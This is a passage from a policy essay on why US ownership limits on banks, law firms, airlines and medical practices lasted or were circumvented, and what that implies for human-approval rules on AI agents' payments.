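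Jerneck cites studies that count against this explanation for the shareholding ban. Incorporation was no more common in industries with high productivity, fast growth or heavy capital investment, and small railroads could be as efficient as large ones. The timing of mergers also suggests that companies wanted to escape price wars. Railroads, which could already merge legally, tended to merge in or near recessions. Companies in other industries did not merge in the recession of 1883 to 1885, when they had no legal means to do so, but did in the downturns after 1888.

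Prices and costs would be better evidence. Suppose two refiners make sugar for 4 cents a pound and sell it for 4.5 cents. If they merge, cut the cost to 3.5 cents and lower the price to 4.2 cents, both owners and customers gain. If the cost stays at 4 cents and the price rises to 5.5 cents, the owners gain only by charging customers more. If the cost falls to 3.5 cents but the price rises to 5 cents, the merger saves money but also harms customers, so the savings would have to be weighed against that harm.

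It also matters whether the government that removes a limit bears the consequences. New Jersey collected fees from companies that did much of their business elsewhere, so its approval is weak evidence that the companies were good for the country. Jerneck found that, across 46 states, those more dependent on corporate taxes were more likely to permit shareholding. If efficiency had been the main reason for permitting it, a state's tax base should have mattered much less.

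Fee income alone does not explain why New Jersey acted first, since New York also ran large deficits and taxed corporations in similar ways. Jerneck's explanation is that New York's party leaders relied on campaign money from transport, utility and insurance companies, which had less interest in the new laws than manufacturers did.

The efficiency explanation is stronger for Glass-Steagall. The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found in 1994 that securities underwritten by banks' affiliates before 1933 defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment banks, which casts doubt on the claim that banks routinely sold customers bad bonds. Amar Gande, Manju Puri and Anthony Saunders reported in 1999 that the fees companies paid to issue bonds fell after commercial banks entered the market. Customers therefore seem to have gained from the Federal Reserve's decisions.

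The case for combining banking with insurance looks weaker. Citigroup spun off Travelers' property insurance business in 2002 and agreed to sell its life insurance business in 2005. If owning them had saved a lot of money, Citigroup would have had good reason to keep them.

Lower fees also appear every year, but a banking crisis may come once in several decades. A study that ended in 2006 would have included most of the savings and almost none of the losses. To distinguish gains in efficiency from the erosion of a safeguard, researchers would need to compare banks that expanded into securities with similar banks that did not, over a period that includes 2008, and include the risk taxpayers took on among the costs.

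## Three ownership limits that lasted for decades

Three other US ownership limits have lasted for most of a century, although investors would pay a great deal to remove them. Nearly every state bars non-lawyers from owning law firms, most states at least partly bar companies from practising medicine, and federal law limits foreigners to 25% of the votes in a US airline. Investors have still found lawful ways to get much of the money and control that the limits on law and medicine deny them.

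### Who may own a law firm

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct, and each state's highest court decides whether to adopt them. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's version of the ownership rule, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* (2015), forbids lawyers to share legal fees with non-lawyers, with a few exceptions. According to the Daily Journal, Rule 5.4 also stops non-lawyers from owning part of a law firm or controlling a lawyer's work as a director or officer. A lawyer who breaks the rule can lose her licence.

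The aim is to protect clients from an owner's interests. Suppose an injured man could settle for $60,000 now or probably win $100,000 in two years. An investor in his lawyer's firm who wants a quick return might press the lawyer to settle.

In an advocacy paper, Behrens and Appel (2022) trace the principle to the ABA's 1908 code of ethics and note that ABA commissions have studied reform for years without changing the ownership policy. However, the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers' *Future of Lawyering Subcommittee's Report* (2024) argues that lawyers can stay independent when non-lawyers are involved. The District of Columbia has allowed a limited form of non-lawyer ownership since 1991, according to the D.C. Bar.

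GGI Global Alliance's *Legal MSOs Are Here* (2026) puts the US legal market at about $500 billion and says roughly half of law firm revenue goes to firms outside the largest 200. Investors therefore see thousands of small firms they could finance and combine.

### Arizona, Utah and England

Arizona's Supreme Court voted unanimously in August 2020 to abolish its version of Rule 5.4, according to *Arizona Carries Regulatory Reform Momentum Forward with Historic Vote* by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. Non-lawyers can now own an Arizona law firm if the court licenses it as an "alternative business structure". The number of licensed firms rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025 (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, *Legal Innovation After Reform*, 2025) and 150 by February 2026 (Merken, *La société d'externalisation d'avocats Axiom ferme un cabinet d'avocats en Arizona*).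 Axiom, a large legal outsourcing company, closed its licensed Arizona firm after deciding to concentrate on other work.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, got its licence in February 2025. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-43* (2025) bars KPMG's law firm from working for clients whose accounts KPMG audits. The law firm's compliance lawyer must also check its policies twice a year and keep a written report.

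Whether clients have suffered is disputed. According to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the newspaper found that more than a dozen licensees, at least 8% of the total, had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection law. At least half of the licensees did business in other states, and some worked more like call centres, collecting cases nationwide and passing them to other lawyers. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money advising applicants.

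Engstrom and colleagues had found very little evidence of harm, but in Arizona they relied on published disciplinary orders, which will be rare if the court seldom looks for misconduct. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told the newspaper that it was "unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time". Knowlton replied that nobody has shown that these firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. She is right that this comparison is missing, so the accusations justify further investigation but do not settle the case against outside owners.

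In March 2026 the court's advisers unanimously backed new rules that would require licensees to do legal work themselves and benefit Arizona residents at least in part. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Opposes Proposed Limits on Its Legal Work Outside Arizona* (2026) reports that KPMG objected to proposals to restrict work in other states. The court plans to check compliance only when licences come up for renewal every two years, according to sud.ua's *Верховний суд Аризони переглядає правила ліцензування юристів*, a Ukrainian account of the newspaper's reporting.

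Utah started with a trial instead of abolishing its ownership limit. It later narrowed the trial, and the number of participants fell from 39 to 11. LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) describes how Utah removed firms that offered only a new form of ownership. The trial may run until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*.

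England and Wales went further with the Legal Services Act 2007, which lets non-lawyers own law firms under licence. Parliament passed it after a government-commissioned review by David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. IAALS's *A Tale of Two States* notes that the English reforms had been in place for a decade when Stanford researchers interviewed firms there for a 2022 study. One act of Parliament changed the rule for the whole jurisdiction, whereas American investors have to persuade each state separately, usually before a court made up of lawyers. English law firms have kept working without the ban, but that alone is little evidence of whether clients gained.

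### How management companies pay investors

In states that keep Rule 5.4, investors can use a management services organisation (MSO). National Law Review's *Law Firm MSOs, Capital and AB 2305* explains that lawyers keep ownership of the law firm and control of its cases. The investor owns the MSO, a separate company that runs the firm's finance, staffing, technology and marketing for a fee.

Suppose a law firm collects $30 million a year from clients, pays its lawyers $12 million and spends $10 million on everything else. The partners own the firm and keep the remaining $8 million. They then sell the back office to an investor's management company for a large upfront payment. The company charges the firm $14 million a year for services that cost $10 million to provide, so the investor makes $4 million a year, half of the old profit, without owning a share in the firm.

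A flat fee is generally lawful because it doesn't depend on what the firm earns, but it may put more pressure on the lawyers than a share of the profits would. If the firm's income falls to $24 million, it still owes $14 million, and the partners lose $2 million. They would then have a strong reason to settle cases quickly for cash, which Rule 5.4 is supposed to prevent.

The deals are becoming large. GGI Global Alliance reports that in April 2026 Rafi Law Group launched a management company with a $125 million investment, which reportedly valued the business at about $450 million. In June, Morgan & Morgan was reportedly considering selling a minority stake for more than $1 billion.

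### The states that pushed back

Several states have responded with new restrictions or refused to open ownership.

| State | Decision | What investors can still do |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawyers may not share fees with most out-of-state firms owned by non-lawyers, and from 2027 investors may not influence decisions in litigation | Own a management company that stays out of those decisions |
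| Colorado | Lawyers may not share fees with non-lawyer owners, or pay management companies a share of revenue, until September 2029 | Charge flat or hourly fees |
| Illinois | Management companies may not charge fees based on a law firm's revenue or profit | Charge other fees, or work with most firms that have revenue of $300 million or more |
| Tennessee | The state's Supreme Court declined in October 2026 to allow non-lawyer ownership | Own a management company that charges flat or hourly fees |

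The new laws do not rely on professional discipline alone. Legal 500's *California Restricts Corporate Investor Control Over Litigation Practices* (2026) explains that a client in California can sue both the lawyer and the investor for $10,000 per violation or three times her losses, whichever is greater. In Colorado, rival law firms can sue too. They cannot claim damages, but a court must order the improper payments to be handed over to the state, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Fee Sharing with Nonlawyers in Legal Practice* (2026). A rival firm may notice an unlawful arrangement that clients would not recognise, and it has a commercial reason to sue.

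Lawyers lobbied for these restrictions. Stricklin (2026), in *IVCA Illinois Legislative Report*, written for the state's venture capital association, says that the Illinois Trial Lawyers Association advanced the Illinois bill. Beecher Local's *Illinois slaps limits on non-lawyer investor power in law firms* (2026) adds that the lawyers who usually oppose its members in court supported the bill too. Some of these lawyers may sincerely want to protect clients, but the bill also protects both groups from competitors with outside money. The final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5487* (2026), mostly leaves out the biggest firms, because it covers those with revenue of $300 million or more only if over half of that revenue comes from fees that depend on winning. Other large firms are still subject to Rule 5.4.

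None of the four states bans management companies. Holland & Knight's *Colorado to Enact HB26-1421, Targeting ABS and MSO Structures in Legal Services* (2026) says that flat fees were already the usual arrangement, so Colorado's law should not change how these companies operate much. The firm also suggests that businesses owned by non-lawyers consider switching to a management company.

Investors, accounting firms and lawyers who want to sell their firms have pushed against the limit on who can own a law firm. Clients bear the losses when an investor's need for income affects their cases, though nobody has measured how often that happens. Arizona repealed the limit and most other states kept it, but investors can still put money into law firms through management companies, and sometimes gain influence over cases too.

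### Foreign votes in US airlines

Congress first restricted foreign ownership of US airlines in 1926, when it required Americans to hold 51% of the votes. It raised the requirement to 75% in 1938. Legislators wanted to protect a young industry and to keep a civilian fleet that the armed forces could use in wartime.

Under the U.S. Code (2010), an airline organised as a corporation counts as American only if US citizens hold at least 75% of the voting interest, and its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers are US citizens. The airline must also be under the "actual control" of US citizens, a test regulators had used for decades before Congress added it to the statute in 2003.

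The last test applies even to airlines that meet the share limit. If a foreign airline buys 25% of the votes in a US carrier, lends it $500 million, leases it every aircraft it flies and can veto its budget, US citizens still hold 75% of the votes but may have little real say. The Department of Transportation examines loans, contracts and vetoes as well as shares, and can refuse or withdraw the certificate that an airline needs to fly.

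The Department of Transportation does not treat every close tie to a foreign company as control. ASTAR, a cargo airline, flew for the foreign-owned delivery company DHL under contracts that committed DHL to use its flights. FedEx and UPS argued that DHL controlled ASTAR. An administrative judge found that ASTAR was a US citizen, and the department let that decision stand in *Order 2004-5-10* (2004). The department was tougher on Virgin America, which had ties to Richard Branson's British company Virgin Group. It tentatively refused the airline a certificate in December 2006 and approved it in 2007, after changes that included replacing the chief executive.

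The most serious attempt to relax the limit came from the Department of Transportation, whose *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2005) proposed a looser reading of "actual control". The United States was then negotiating an aviation agreement with the European Union, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) listed foreign ownership among the issues the tentative agreement had left open. A revised proposal in May 2006 would have given foreign minority investors more say in commercial decisions, while US citizens kept control of safety, security and military airlift. The department called the existing restrictions on such investors "unnecessary and anachronistic", but it withdrew the proposal in December 2006 after strong opposition in Congress.

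This looks a lot like the Federal Reserve's reinterpretation of Glass-Steagall, but here Congress objected before the change took effect. The department could interpret "actual control" more loosely, but it could not change the 75% requirement because Congress had written it into the statute.

The three largest US airlines each take in more than $50 billion a year, so control of one would be valuable. If a foreign buyer would pay 30% above the market price for an airline worth $20 billion, the limit on foreign ownership would cost its shareholders $6 billion. Airlines can get some of the benefits of a merger through joint ventures, in which a US and a foreign carrier coordinate schedules and share revenue on international routes. But the foreign partner doesn't gain control of the US airline or its domestic flights.

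Foreign investors, European negotiators and, for a time, the department pushed against the limit. Airline shareholders bear the cost through lower share prices, and passengers may bear some of it if new airlines struggle to raise money. The limit has held, and its purpose has survived better than Rule 5.4's.

### Company control of medical practices

The ban on companies practising medicine rests on the idea that a doctor should not have to choose between a patient's health and an owner's profit. Oregon's version dates from 1947, when the state's supreme court ruled against an optical company, according to National Law Review's *Oregon SB 951, Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025). Most states have some form of the ban. Medical boards, state attorneys general and courts enforce it. A doctor who lends her name to an unlawful arrangement can lose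 her licence, and a court may refuse to enforce the contracts behind it.

In Oregon, doctors must own a majority of any corporation formed to practise medicine, except hospitals and certain rural clinics. Companies got around this with what lawyers call the "friendly PC" model, named after the professional corporation that owns the practice.

1. A doctor on good terms with the management company holds all the shares in the practice. She may also be the company's employee or one of its officers.
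2. The practice employs the doctors and nurses. The management company provides the premises, equipment, billing and office staff for a fee.
3. The fee takes most or all of the practice's profit.
4. A separate agreement often lets the company make the owner sell her shares, for a token price, to another doctor it chooses.

Suppose the practice earns $5 million a year after paying its medical staff, and the management company charges it $4.9 million. The doctor legally owns and controls the practice, but she depends on the company's approval because it can have another doctor buy her shares for $100 if she refuses to shorten appointments.

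Mondaq's *Law Firms* reports that investors have put "hundreds of billions" of dollars over 15 years into medical, dental, veterinary and similar practices, nearly all of it through management companies. It is harder to establish how many practices they control, because a doctor is the registered owner of each one. Several large investor-backed health companies, including Envision Healthcare and Steward Health Care, have gone bankrupt. Their lenders lost money, and such failures can also hurt patients and staff.

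Oregon's governor signed Senate Bill 951 in June 2025 to stop these arrangements. A legislative staff summary cited a medical journal article on the old ban, "A Doctrine in Name Only". Under the new law, a management company's shareholders, directors, officers and employees generally may not own, direct or work for a practice the company manages (Plural Policy, *SB 951*, 2025). Health Law Advisor's *Oregon SB 951, Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine, Is Signed* (2025) calls it the strictest law of its kind in the country.

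The law also restricts contracts that stop doctors from joining a competitor or criticising the company. Such contracts make it hard for a doctor to resist pressure, even if she owns every share.

It is too early to tell whether the law works. Since January 2026 it has applied to arrangements made after it was signed, but McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025) notes that existing ones have until January 2029 to comply. Legislators were already preparing amendments when the governor signed it. Companies might respond by finding owners who have no formal tie to them but still depend on them for money.

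Private equity firms and doctors who wanted to sell their practices pushed against the medical limit. If the pursuit of profit worsens care, patients and medical staff bear much of the harm. The limit is still law in most states, but companies have worked around it so successfully that doctors often own their practices in name only.

### Four explanations for why the limits lasted

| | Law firms | Airlines | Medical practices |
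|---|---|---|---|
| An organised group benefits | Lawyers | US airlines and their staff | Doctors, though many gain by selling |
| Somebody can lose a licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials can see a violation | Ownership, but rarely influence | Ownership, and control after an investigation | Ownership, but rarely influence |
| Rivals operate outside the rule | Some, mostly from Arizona | None on domestic routes | Hospitals, in some states |
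| The text survives | In nearly every state | Yes | In most states |
| The purpose survives | Partly | Mostly | Often not |

Organised groups are most useful for defending a limit against repeal, as the Illinois lawyers showed, though they don't always succeed. Investment banks fought for Glass-Steagall in court, and it was still repealed. Groups are less useful against workarounds, because their members may profit from them. A partner about to retire may want to keep outside competitors away and also sell half of the firm's future profits to an investor. He can do both if the law bans outside ownership but allows management companies.

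The threat of losing a licence deters outright violations but not lawful workarounds. If a lawyer earns $100,000 a year more than she would in another job and has 20 years left to work, her licence is worth about $2 million. A 5% chance of losing it costs her $100,000 on average, more than many investors would pay her to break the rule. All three limits are backed by licences, so licensing cannot explain why the airline rule still serves its purpose better than the medical one.

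How easily regulators can see who is in control explains more of that difference. The Department of Transportation oversees relatively few airlines and can spend months on one case, while state officials deal with hundreds of thousands of doctors. The department also examines who actually controls an airline, so an investor gains little by changing only the name on the shares.

Protection from outside rivals matters at least as much. Foreign airlines may not carry passengers between US cities, so a US airline that obeys the ownership rule doesn't lose domestic business to one that ignores it. Lawyers and doctors have similar protection because they need a licence in each state where they practise. When Arizona's firms spread nationwide, California could discipline its own lawyers for sharing fees with them, whereas New York had no comparable power over New Jersey's corporations.

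### The problem with studying survivors

These explanations come from three rules chosen because they survived. Suppose 80% of ownership limits have an organised group behind them, and such groups make no difference to survival. Three surviving limits picked at random would still all have a group behind them about half the time. Finding the same feature in every survivor is therefore weak evidence that the feature helps limits survive.

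A better study would list every ownership limit in force in, say, 1950 and count how many still worked decades later. The two limits that failed provide a small check. Banks had licences and regulators who examined them, yet Glass-Steagall did not last. Firms under both failed limits faced strong outside rivals, while airlines, whose limit has held best, face almost none at home. This suggests that outside competition weakens ownership limits, but five cases are too few to establish it.

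Comparing places with different versions of the same rule would help more, and Oregon may provide the best test. If its medical practices change their staffing or prices after 2029 while similar practices in other states don't, researchers could estimate how much the old ban had failed to prevent.

### Which explanations apply to AI agents

A cap on agents' payments that banks, card issuers and brokers must enforce has some of the airline rule's advantages, because these firms can lose their licences and are few enough for regulators to inspect. Most agent developers don't need a licence to sell an agent, and someone who runs one from a self-held crypto wallet has no licence to lose.

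Human approval also lacks a well-organised group of defenders. Auditors and accountants earn money from company controls, but no profession earns its living by checking what shoppers' agents buy. Merchants and banks defend human approval mainly when they would bear the losses. Competition from outside banking also makes approval harder to maintain, because a customer who dislikes her bank's limits may be able to move money into stablecoins and let an agent spend it from there.

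Companies could easily copy the medical workaround. If a law required a person to approve each payment but didn't require that person to be the principal, a company could hire people to approve requests for thousands of customers. At two seconds each, one worker could approve 14,400 payments in an eight-hour shift. Every payment would have a person's name attached, much as every managed medical practice has a doctor on its share register. State bans on AI personhood have the same weakness, because they don't regulate control.

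Regulators could instead copy the airline test and examine who actually controls the money. They could ask a bank or broker who can raise an agent's cap, how quickly the principal can stop the agent, and how often the people who approve payments refuse them. This would take more work than checking for a signature, and would be practical mainly where the agent's transactions go through a licensed firm.
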